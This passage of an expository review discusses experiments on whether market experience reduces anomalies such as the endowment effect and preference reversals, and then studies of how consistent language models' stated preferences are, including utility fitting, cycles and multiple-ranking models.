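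The selection problem arises here too, so List and Millimet gave some of the non-traders about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, again depending on the hour of their visit. Seven months later, they retested as many children as they could, this time with gum and candy bars. Of the 42 returning children who had received the gift, 40 had traded at least some of it. Their violations had fallen by 1.93 on average, while violations had risen by 0.09 among the 23 children who had received no gift and stayed out of the market. The gap of about two violations is large, but with a p-value of 0.08 it is only weak evidence.

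The 19 children who became regular traders reduced their violations by an average of 3.58, compared with 0.43 for the 21 who sold or swapped their gifts and then stopped. Practice may explain the difference, but the children chose whether to continue, and perhaps those who were already learning quickly enjoyed trading more.

The main comparison has a similar problem, because it leaves out eight children who received no gift but started trading anyway, and whose violations fell by about four. If every child is counted in the group assigned by their hour of arrival, violations fell by an average of roughly 1.6 with the gift and 1.0 without it, so the difference attributable to the gift is only about 0.6. List and Millimet's own estimates that use the random assignment in this way are also smaller or very imprecise, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 104 of the original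 277 children came back, so it is even harder to know how far the results apply to the rest.

List and Millimet estimate with their other methods that trading reduces violations by about 1.3, roughly the same reduction as two and a half years of age in their sample. When they include the children who were already traders, the estimate is 2.3, so they attribute about half of the apparent benefit to selection. In the published version, they used more than 800 subjects and again concluded that markets make choices more consistent. The evidence suggests that trading has some real effect, but the random part of the 2004 design can't establish its size.

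The children's improvement is harder to attribute to reduced uncertainty about trading, because choosing a snack from a list involves no exchange. They also had not learned their taste for gum by trading cards. Market experience may have made them better at comparing combinations of goods, which would be a gain in capability. The experiment cannot show whether they needed to lose money on bad trades or would have learned as much by comparing offers.

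List and Millimet also ran markets in which every buyer was a child who had failed the GARP test. Within a few rounds, prices still moved toward the level standard theory predicts. But sellers took most of the gains when buyers were inexperienced and inconsistent, and shared them more evenly with experienced, consistent buyers. A market can therefore work well overall while inconsistent people do badly in it.

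### Experienced people who still show the bias

Some other experienced groups appear to show a much stronger endowment effect than List's dealers. *Real-world Endowment* (Ariely, 2012) describes a student project by Sean Tamm that tested 30 car salespeople and 46 estate agents with mugs. Those who owned a mug asked about three times as much for it as the others would pay. This is weak evidence, partly because people who negotiate for a living may open with a high price out of habit.

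Stronger evidence comes from India, where a lottery sometimes decides which applicants get shares when a company first sells them to the public. Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2018), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, studied 1.5 million investors who had entered these lotteries. Winners and losers had all wanted the shares, and once trading opened, losers could buy them and winners could sell, so luck in the lottery should have had little effect on who owned the shares later. But winners were still more likely to hold them one month, six months and two years afterwards.

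The gap was smaller among investors with more experience of these share offers, as List's results would suggest, but Anagol and colleagues still found it among very experienced ones. It also persisted among highly active investors, so inertia alone can't explain it. The lottery randomly assigned shares but not experience, so the study is much stronger evidence that the effect exists in real markets than that experience reduces it. Shares also differ from souvenirs because their future value is uncertain. Engelmann and Hollard expected experience to reduce the effect less for gambles, because trading doesn't remove a gamble's own risk.

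Professional traders can even do worse than students. Haigh and List (2005), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, compared 64 students with 54 people who worked on the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade. Myopic loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains while judging investments over too short a period. It makes people turn down a good bet when they consider one round at a time, even though they would accept several rounds together.

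In each of nine rounds, participants could bet any part of 100 units. They had a one-third chance of gaining 2.5 times their stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. Let λ be the weight a person puts on losses relative to gains. The value of betting one unit once is

⅓(2.5) − ⅔λ

which is positive only if λ is below 1.25. Over three rounds, one win is enough to cover two losses, so the person comes out behind only by losing all three. The value of the three bets together is

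(1/27)(7.5) + (6/27)(4) + (12/27)(0.5) − (8/27)(3λ)

which is positive if λ is below about 1.56. A person with a λ of 1.4 would therefore refuse the single bet but accept the set of three.

Half the participants chose a bet and saw the result in every round. The others set one bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. Students bet an average of 51 units with frequent results and 62.5 with infrequent ones. The traders bet 45 and 75, a difference more than twice as large. When betting the money they had just won, the traders staked less than 40% of it with frequent results and about 60% with infrequent ones. Haigh and List had expected the bias to be weaker among professionals.

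The comparison shows that years in a market with constant gains and losses need not remove a bias, even among people whose work is judging risk. It doesn't show that working on a trading floor made the traders more sensitive to losses, because they chose their careers, and people with that tendency might have gone into the job or stayed in it for other reasons. *Myopic Loss Aversion* describes a later field experiment that also found the bias in professional traders.

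Haigh and List suggest that choices between gambles may involve different mental processes from choices between souvenirs. The kind of feedback may also matter, because a card trader who refuses a good swap can see what they missed, while a futures trader who loses on a good bet sees a loss, just as they would after a bad bet. In the Chicago experiment, seeing every result made people bet less on a gamble that made money on average.

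## Repeated markets and losses from inconsistent choices

List rewarded his card traders for every trade, whether or not it suited them. Experimenters have tested more directly whether losses make people more consistent, by taking money from them whenever their answers contradict each other. These experiments use preference reversal, in which a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Most people who lost money this way soon stopped contradicting themselves. People in ordinary markets rarely lose money so directly for being inconsistent, and the effects of those markets on consistency are much more mixed.

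### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) used a typical pair of gambles. The safer gamble gives an 81% chance of £4, worth £3.24 on average, and the long shot gives a 19% chance of £18, worth £3.42. These averages are close, so a sensible person could prefer either gamble. But someone who would rather play the safer gamble shouldn't ask for more money to give up the long shot than to give up the safer one.

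Experimenters usually find out a person's price for a gamble by asking for the lowest amount the person would sell it for and then drawing an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the person sells and receives the offer. Otherwise they play the gamble. The stated price affects whether they sell but not the amount they receive if they do, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

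The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic first reported the pattern in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). With real payoffs, people chose the safer gamble but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and made the opposite mistake in only 5%. Careless slips should produce both mistakes, so the imbalance suggests a bias. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

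Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 and instead confirmed it. They suspected that people had answered carelessly because little was at stake. But the usual reversal made up 29% of responses when people received a flat fee and 26% when they played for real money.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a gamble by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward for the chance of losing, but not by enough. The long shot needs a much larger adjustment, so it ends up overpriced. When people choose between two gambles, they don't have to name an amount of money, so the size of the prize influences them less.

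Most preference reversals are not cycles in people's choices. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1990 by offering people a sum of money that fell between the prices they had put on two gambles. Suppose someone chooses the safer gamble over the long shot, but prices the safer gamble at £3 and the long shot at £5, and the sum is £4. If their choices form a cycle, they will also take the long shot over £4 and £4 over the safer gamble. Only 10% of the 620 cases that allowed this test fit that pattern. In 66%, people took the money over both gambles, even though they had priced the long shot above it. People can therefore choose consistently and still name prices that contradict their choices.

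### Three trades that lose £2

Suppose this person has £7 in cash, and an experimenter can make them trade according to their answers. They chose the safer gamble over the long shot, so they must swap the long shot for the safer gamble if offered the trade. They must also buy or sell either gamble at the price they named for it.

| Trade | Cash afterwards | Gamble held afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | £7 | None |
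| Buys the long shot for £5 | £2 | Long shot |
| Swaps it for the safer gamble | £2 | Safer gamble |
| Sells the safer gamble for £3 | £5 | None |

The person ends up with no gamble, as before, and £2 less. If they don't change their answers, the experimenter can take another £2 in the same way.

The pump works only if people would both buy and sell at the price they named. Someone with an endowment effect might ask £5 for the long shot but pay only £3 for it. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) dealt with this by asking for a single "fair" price and warning participants that they might have to make any trade consistent with their answers.

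Chu and Chu gave 83 people three pairs of gambles, one pair at a time. If someone's prices contradicted their choice, the experimenter ran the money pump once, for real money, and then asked about the same pair again. This continued until the person's prices and choice agreed.

On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds of losses to stop. Only five of them reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third. Of the 54 people who had been consistent on the first pair, 11 reversed on the second, and one of those 11 reversed again on the third.

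These figures overstate how much people learned from their losses, because some of the 29 would probably have been consistent on the second pair anyway. The 29 reversed on that pair about as often (17%) as people who had not yet lost anything (20%). The third pair gives better evidence. By then, 40 people had been through the pump and one of them reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had never lost money. The people who had lost money were originally more inconsistent, so they seem to have learned something, although the numbers are small.

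A 1985 experiment by Joyce Berg and colleagues had a comparison group. Everyone chose between and priced six pairs of gambles, then repeated the task. In one group, the experimenters ran the money pump on each reversal after the first run. According to Braga, reversals per person fell from 2.42 to 1.60 in that group, but only from 1.89 to 1.68 in the other. Braga concludes that exploitation made people less inconsistent. That is plausible, but the exploited group started with more reversals than the other group and ended with about as many, so some of its improvement may have come from an unusually bad first run.

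It's also unclear what Chu and Chu's participants learned. They could not play the gambles, so they could avoid losses by matching their prices to their choices without thinking about which gamble they liked.

### Whether the lesson carries over

If people learn only how to stop others from exploiting their inconsistent choices, they should become inconsistent again once nobody is exploiting them. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested this by giving people some choices with market-like discipline and others without it. The improvement in consistency carried over to the choices without discipline, even when these were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear, instead of money.

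People stopped reversing mainly by lowering their price for the long shot, while their choices changed less. We would expect this if the original mistake was overpricing. But people could also have learned a cruder rule, such as "name low prices for unlikely prizes", which would remove the usual reversal without making them more consistent in general. Someone who prefers the long shot and follows this rule too strictly will price it below the safer gamble, which is the opposite reversal.

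A later experiment gives some support to the cruder explanation. Loomes and colleagues report that people whom Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren had put through a money pump also named lower prices afterwards for unlikely prizes that were not part of any pair. There was no choice for these prices to contradict, so people can't have been correcting an inconsistency. The lower prices could still have been an improvement if people had been overpricing unlikely prizes.

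Cherry and Shogren also found similar effects when participants lost no money and only heard about money pumps through hypothetical examples. Those examples were instruction, not feedback on a person's own choices. The success of the money pump therefore doesn't prove that people need losses to learn, because a loss also shows them which of their answers are inconsistent, and telling them may work as well.

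### Learning in markets without a money pump

Few people encounter a money pump outside a laboratory. Professional traders exploit inconsistent prices in financial markets, but someone who overpays for a used car just loses the extra money. Many experimenters have therefore studied auctions in which people can lose money on bad bids but nobody deliberately exploits their inconsistent choices.

Three hypotheses could explain why people's bids change in these auctions. The refining hypothesis is that market experience improves people's judgment in general, so everyone's bids move closer to their real preferences. The market discipline hypothesis is that people correct only the errors that cause them losses. The shaping hypothesis is that bids move toward the prices people have seen, even when those prices contain no information about what the good is worth to them.

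In one kind of auction, each seller names the lowest price they would accept, the middle one becomes the market price, and everyone who asked for less sells at that price. Suppose a seller asks £5 for a gamble that is worth £3 to them. If the market price is £4, the seller keeps the gamble and misses a £1 gain, so market discipline predicts a lower ask next time. If the market price is £2, keeping the gamble was the right decision, so the seller has no reason to notice the mistake. Refining predicts a lower ask in both cases. Shaping does too, but because it predicts that asks move toward the market price, the seller's ask would keep moving toward £2 even after it fell below £3.

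The hypotheses therefore make different predictions about an anomaly such as the gap between buying and selling prices. Under refining, it should shrink for everybody. Under market discipline, it should disappear from market prices but may survive among people whose bids are far from those prices. Shaping pulls bids together without changing the middle bid, so it can't remove an anomaly from the market price in this kind of auction.

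In other auctions, shaping is easy to mistake for learning. Suppose five buyers bid £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5 for a mug, and five sellers ask £3, £4, £5, £6 and £7. The middle bid is £3 and the middle ask is £5. In a common design, the second-highest bid sets the price for buyers and the second-lowest ask sets it for sellers, so both prices are £4. If all the bids and asks drift toward £4, the gap between the middle bid and the middle ask closes, even though nobody has learned anything about mugs.

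Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler found evidence of such drift in 2001. In their ten-person auctions for coffee mugs, buyers' bids rose and sellers' asks fell when the second-best offer set the price, and the reverse happened when the ninth-best offer set it. If participants had simply been discovering what a mug was worth to them, the pricing rule should not have reversed the direction of change.

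Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, used median-price auctions to separate learning from shaping, the tendency of bids to move toward earlier prices. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, as learning predicts, but bids also showed shaping. This is evidence against the idea that markets only refine people's judgment.

Their 2007 experiment tested buying and selling prices and preference reversal together. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven and had them buy and sell each of the two gambles described above in six-round auctions. The students saw the price after every round, but the gambles were not played until the end, when each student also chose between the two.

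The results for the long shot are what market discipline predicts. The gap between the middle ask and the middle bid averaged £1.65 in the first round and £0.20 in the sixth, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The average gap among all the students fell from £1.46 to £0.53 but remained statistically significant.

Preference reversals hardly changed. The table shows how many of the 175 students made each kind.

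| Prices used | Chose safer gamble, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer gamble higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly for both buying and selling. Students whose bids were close to the market price should have learned the most from market discipline, but they still made the usual reversal significantly more often than its opposite.

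The two anomalies probably respond differently because they have different causes. Some of the gap between buying and selling prices comes from bargaining habits, such as asking high and offering low, and people can learn in an auction that these habits make them miss good trades. Preference reversal seems to come from the way people work out a price. In an auction, a person's result depends on how their price compares with other people's prices, not on whether it matches their own choice between the gambles. With a money pump, they lose money because their price and their choice don't match.

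### Prices that people learn from anyway

*Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) went further by varying whether the market penalised mistakes. In repeated auctions with 204 students, some faced prices so good or so bad that they could hardly make a costly mistake. For example, if a gamble's top prize is £10 and the market price is £12, its owner should sell however much they value the gamble. Any change in these students' valuations must come from something other than correcting costly errors.

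These students' valuations still moved toward the prices they saw. In a separate test, Isoni and colleagues influenced the price students expected before trading began, which also shifted their valuations. Exposing the students to market discipline again sometimes weakened the effects but did not eliminate them. Isoni and colleagues think people have some underlying preferences, but that these are imprecise and irrelevant prices can influence them for a long time.

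Shaping may also explain part of an apparently successful experiment on preference reversal. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had groups of five people sell gambles in repeated auctions in which the second-lowest ask set the price. Among people who chose the safer gamble, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75% in their first asks to 28% in their fifth. But among those who chose the long shot, the share who priced the safer gamble higher rose from 8% to 33%, so people's choices and prices still often disagreed.

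The market price in these auctions was lower than most people's asks, and asks for long shots varied more than asks for safer gambles. If asks drifted toward the price, those for long shots would fall most, which would reduce the usual reversal even if people didn't understand their preferences any better. Cox and Grether did find that asks followed earlier prices. Another explanation, suggested by Braga, is that people saw long shots lose repeatedly, because four of the five people in each auction kept their gamble and played it every round.

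Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, compared these two explanations directly. Their two experiments with repeated auctions found little sign that people followed prices, but strong evidence that people lowered their bids after bad outcomes. Moderate experience eliminated the usual preference reversal. With more experience, people began to show the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer gamble higher.

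Bad outcomes could make people lower their prices too much. If a gamble has a 19% chance of winning, about a third of people who play it five times will lose every time (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35). If they cut their price after each loss, they may at first correct an overestimate and then go on to undervalue the gamble. A researcher who stopped the experiment between those two points would conclude that the market had made people consistent.

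Isoni and colleagues found shaping with a more specialised design, and Braga and colleagues' result does not rule it out. Together, the experiments make the refining hypothesis hard to defend as a general rule. Markets correct some costly errors, but people also react to prices and bad luck that reveal little about their own preferences.

### Practice with and without feedback

Most of these experiments combine practice with some kind of feedback. In a Swiss experiment in 1982, for example, Werner Pommerehne and colleagues had people go through the same choices and prices twice. In one group, the usual preference reversal fell from about 33% of responses to 18%. But the participants had played one of their decisions for real between the two runs, so thinking about the questions again might not have been enough to cause the drop.

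Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker separated practice from feedback in 2006 using the Allais paradox. In the classic version of the paradox, people make two choices:

- a sure $1 million, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No expected-utility function can produce both answers. Let u₁ be the utility of $1 million and u₅ the utility of $5 million, and set the utility of nothing at zero. Taking the sure million means that

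u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅

Subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides gives 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅. But taking the chance of $5 million in the second choice means the reverse, 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment by Van de Kuilen and Wakker in which practice reduced violations only when people also received feedback. Practice alone gives people time to notice a contradiction or find a better method. If that were enough, people without feedback should have improved too.

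As feedback, people saw how the gambles turned out. This may have given them a more realistic feel for the probabilities, so that the small chance of winning nothing seemed less alarming. If so, feedback improved their consistency indirectly, whereas a loss from a money pump would have shown them that two of their choices conflicted. Seeing outcomes could also have misled them, as bad outcomes eventually did in Braga and colleagues' auctions.

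*Preference Discovery* gives a reason to expect slow learning here. In Delaney and colleagues' model, tastes for risk are harder to learn than tastes for ordinary goods, because a person who plays a gamble once sees only one of its possible results and may draw the wrong conclusion.

### Orderly markets with random traders

A market can produce sensible results even if its traders are inconsistent. The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder made this point in 1993 by filling a simulated market with "zero-intelligence" traders, computer programs that made random offers. They used a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can make offers at any time and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an ask.

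In one version, the programs could offer any price, and the market worked badly. In the other, buyers could not bid more than the good was worth to them, and sellers could not ask less than the good cost them. The programs still had no memory or strategy, but they captured nearly all the possible gains from trade.

For example, two buyers value a good at £10 and £6, and two sellers have costs of £4 and £8. The largest possible total gain is £6, when the £10 buyer trades with the £4 seller and the other two don't trade. The price doesn't affect this total, because it only divides the £6 between them. If trading continues until no profitable trade is left, the smallest possible total gain is £4, when the £10 buyer trades with the £8 seller and the £6 buyer trades with the £4 seller. The £10 buyer and the £4 seller are also the most likely pair to trade first, because they could agree on any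 price between £4 and £10, while each of the other possible pairs has a range of only £2.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the market's rules were responsible and that traders did not need to seek profit. Gjerstad and Shachat disagree in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. They argue that no ordinary market prevents buyers from bringing more money than a good is worth to them, so this restriction is really a rule about how the traders behave. By following it, the programs avoid every trade that would make them worse off, which is a basic form of rationality.

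Gjerstad and Shachat also show that the random traders' prices never stabilize. In their simulations of Gode and Sunder's model, the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.5, compared with 1.7 in experiments with people. Programs that learned in a simple way from earlier offers also achieved 1.7. Stable prices therefore seem to require some learning, although traders can reach an efficient outcome by doing little more than avoiding losses.

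This criticism refutes the claim that rationality is unnecessary, but market efficiency is still poor evidence that traders choose consistently. A random buyer who values a good at £10 might bid £9 for it one moment and £2 the next, so its bids don't reflect a stable price, let alone a stable ranking of several goods. The same problem arises with people. In Loomes and colleagues' auctions, the gap between buying and selling prices had almost disappeared from market prices by the sixth round, but many of the students setting those prices still put a higher price on one gamble while choosing the other.

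## Preference consistency in models of increasing capability

Economists began testing language models with the purchase tasks they already used on people. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices. They ran a test of 25 decisions 100 times in each of four settings. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. GPT's CCEI scores were high in all four settings and were higher than those of 347 Americans on the same tasks. But the scores fell when the researchers quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, even though the budgets were unchanged, and when the model had to pick from 11 listed options instead of dividing the points freely.

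Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated two of these tests with four newer models. On the risky assets, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged a perfect 1.000, while two much smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.980 and 0.953. Putting all 25 decisions into one prompt lowered the small models' scores but not the large ones', as did replacing free division with a list of options.

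A perfect score on this test doesn't take much skill. A model that spends 50 points on each good, whatever the prices, passes GARP every time, because those purchases maximize a utility function equal to the product of the two amounts. The test also can't rank models that all score close to 1.

### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used a much more varied set of options. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 18 open and five proprietary models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments, each model answered each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, which gave 20 answers per pair.

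The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs, estimated the utilities, and then added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few questions so far.

They estimated the utilities with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

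P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. If the means are 2 apart, it picks x 98% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then checked how often the fitted means predicted a language model's usual answer on pairs left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose steadily with model capability. The stronger models also gave more one-sided answers, and their choices formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples were cyclic.

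Mazeika and colleagues also estimated models' utilities for gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared them with expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to judge the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. Across models, the correlation between capability and the size of the gap was −0.68 for these gambles.

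This result depends on an assumption about how to measure utility. When outcomes are guaranteed, only the order of their utilities matters for choosing between them, but the expected utility of a gamble also depends on the distances between those utilities. The Thurstonian model infers the distances from how often the language model's answers vary, so it places two outcomes far apart if the language model almost always ranks them the same way. If the answers never varied, they would show the order of the outcomes but not the distances.

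The more capable models' choices over time moved toward a pattern that can cause inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after one to 60 months. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a sum by 1 + kn if it arrives in n months, fitted the choices of more capable models better. If k is 0.1, the chooser takes $1,000 today over $1,080 next month, because $1,080 divided by 1.1 is only $982. If both dates are a year later, the values are $455 and $470, so the chooser plans to wait for the $1,080. When the year has passed, the chooser will take the $1,000 instead. Mazeika and colleagues always offered one payment immediately, so they didn't observe such a reversal.

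### Capability on the horizontal axis

Mazeika and colleagues plot these results against each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They often describe the results as effects of scale, but MMLU scores don't directly measure a model's size or the computing power used to train it. A recent small model can outscore an older one several times its size if its developers used better data.

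MMLU scores may also partly reflect how well a model handles multiple-choice questions, which is narrower than general capability. Both MMLU and the preference questions use lettered answers, so a model that has trouble matching letters to options will score lower on MMLU and choose less consistently. Some of the correlation between knowledge and consistency could come from this shared format.

The comparison includes no base models. An appendix lists 33 models, more than the 23 in the main experiments, and all are chat or instruction-tuned versions from 2023 or 2024. Models with higher MMLU scores could therefore have had more pretraining, better instruction data or more preference tuning, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

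### How sharper answers reduce cycles

A model can produce fewer cycles without having a better ranking. Suppose it ranks A above B above C, and each answer follows this ranking with probability p. The answers form a cycle in two cases. The model can follow the ranking on A–B and B–C but go against it on A–C, which has probability p²(1 − p). Or it can follow the ranking on A–C and go against it on the other two pairs, which has probability p(1 − p)². The total is

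p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

This is 25% when p is 0.5, 9% when p is 0.9 and about 1% when p is 0.99. The ranking is the same in all three cases, and only the reliability of the answers changes.

Pooling repeated answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If p is 0.6, even the correct ranking would predict the majority of 20 answers only about 81% of the time, counting ties as half, and about 15% of triples would still be cyclic. Decisiveness also rose with capability in Mazeika and colleagues' data, so it could explain part of both the fall in cycles and the better fit.

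Certainty alone can't explain the low rate of cycles in the most capable models. A model that answered every question with complete certainty but had picked its answers at random would still produce cycles in a quarter of triples. A rate below 1% is therefore strong evidence that the most capable models' answers come close to a single ranking. The higher rates in less capable models are much weaker evidence that those models lack one.

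Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict a model's choices from its internal activity as it processed each outcome separately. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the fitted utilities, so the network seems to contain something like a ranking. But the probes are trained on the model's own choices, so erratic answers would make them less accurate too.

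Buchanan and Foster provide better evidence about small models. For models with public weights, they read the probability of each answer directly, without sampling. The table shows three pairs of related models. The second column gives the probability, calculated from their estimates, of choosing a portfolio worth one unit more under their formula V = μ − βR. One unit equals one percentage point of expected return.

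| Model | Chooses the option worth one unit more | Transitive chains | Third-option score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 99.4% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 95.7% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% | 98.3% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 98.6% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81% | 96.8% | 0.12 |

The smaller Llama has very weak preferences but an almost perfectly transitive ranking. Anyone who sampled one answer per question would find many cycles and might conclude that the model has no ranking. In all three pairs, the larger model is more decisive, but transitivity barely changes. Comparing two portfolios described by two numbers each is easy, so small models may still lack a clear ranking of more complicated outcomes.

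The last column tests the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a clearly worse third option shouldn't change the odds between the first two. A score of 1 means the odds didn't change. Larger models score lower in every pair, which looks like a decline in consistency, but sharper answers can explain much of it too. The score is

2 / (1 + e^|D|)

where D is the change in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the third option shifts the relative value of the other two by the same amount in both models, D will be larger in the more decisive one. The 70B Llama's preferences are about four times as strong as the 8B's. Scaling up the smaller model's shift by that factor predicts a score of about 0.68, below the 0.76 that the larger one achieved. For Qwen3 14B, the same rough calculation predicts 0.36, close to the actual 0.32. Larger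 models don't seem to be more easily distracted once their sharper answers are taken into account.

Decisiveness similarly affects the models' bias toward one label when two portfolios are identical. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models forced to choose express indifference by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Treating such answers as ties also made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models. This explanation is reasonable, but it means a study using only one order would mistake ties for strong preferences.

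### One noisy ranking or several

Some of the models' remaining inconsistency is systematic rather than random noise around a ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four tasks: choosing the funnier of two jokes, which of two people to sacrifice when a car is out of control, the more populous of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair several times, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

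Chawla and colleagues checked for strong stochastic transitivity. If a chooser picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, this condition requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates:

P(A over C) ≥ max[ P(A over B), P(B over C) ]

One test of consistency requires, for example, that a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time also picks A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, its usual answers still form a ranking, but it fails the test. Any chooser with a single ranking and the same amount of noise in every item will pass, apart from chance variation.

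To allow for chance, Chawla and colleagues estimated how far each model would fall short if its choices came from a single ranking plus random noise. They ordered the items by how often each was chosen, fitted a rising curve that predicted the choice between two items from the gap between them, and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. This remained true when they analysed each wording and order separately, so sensitivity to phrasing can't be the whole explanation.

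Some inconsistent preferences formed cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A model's preferences may form a cycle because the model switches between several rankings. Suppose a third of its answers come from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Each answer follows a consistent ranking, but the pooled answers form a cycle. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet found the same problem in voting.

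Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model with up to five such rankings. In each answer, the language model uses ranking k with some probability and then chooses i over j with probability

α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

where α is the chance of picking at random and θ is an item's score in that ranking. On answers held back from the fitting, this usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was greatest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

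The number of rankings needed, weighted by how often each was used, varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, it was about 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for a large group of people and one for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Gemma also needed one for the cities and the half-lives, but about three for the jokes. The higher figures are uncertain because the method was less reliable with five rankings in tests on simulated data.

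A model that uses several rankings may not have several sets of values. Four of the seven models needed more than two rankings for city populations, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver near the bottom in its main ranking and third in two others, almost level with New York. This looks like patchy knowledge, which should improve with capability. Needing only one ranking doesn't guarantee knowledge either. The small OLMo 3 7B needed only one for half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suspect that models like it knew too little to be confused in several different ways.

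These results are less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues' analysis than they first appear. Chawla and colleagues reject the Thurstonian model, among others, but Mazeika and colleagues' version lets the noise differ between outcomes, so a single ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2.5, 2 and 0, and variances of 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The model then gives A over B 60% of the time and B over C 98% of the time, but A over C only 89% of the time, when strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 98%. The outcomes still have a single ranking, and the violation arises because A's value is noisier than the others.

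Unequal noise may also explain why one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on three tasks, even though the model failed the transitivity test on all four. But unequal noise can't produce a cycle in a model's most common answers, because in the Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. A single ranking therefore doesn't explain GPT-OSS's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman, whether the noise is equal or unequal.

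### Prices that don't add up

A model can rank options consistently but give inconsistent values for the differences between them. Suppose it judges B to be worth $20 more than A, C $20 more than B, and C $100 more than A. Its ranking is transitive, but the first two differences add up to $40, not $100.

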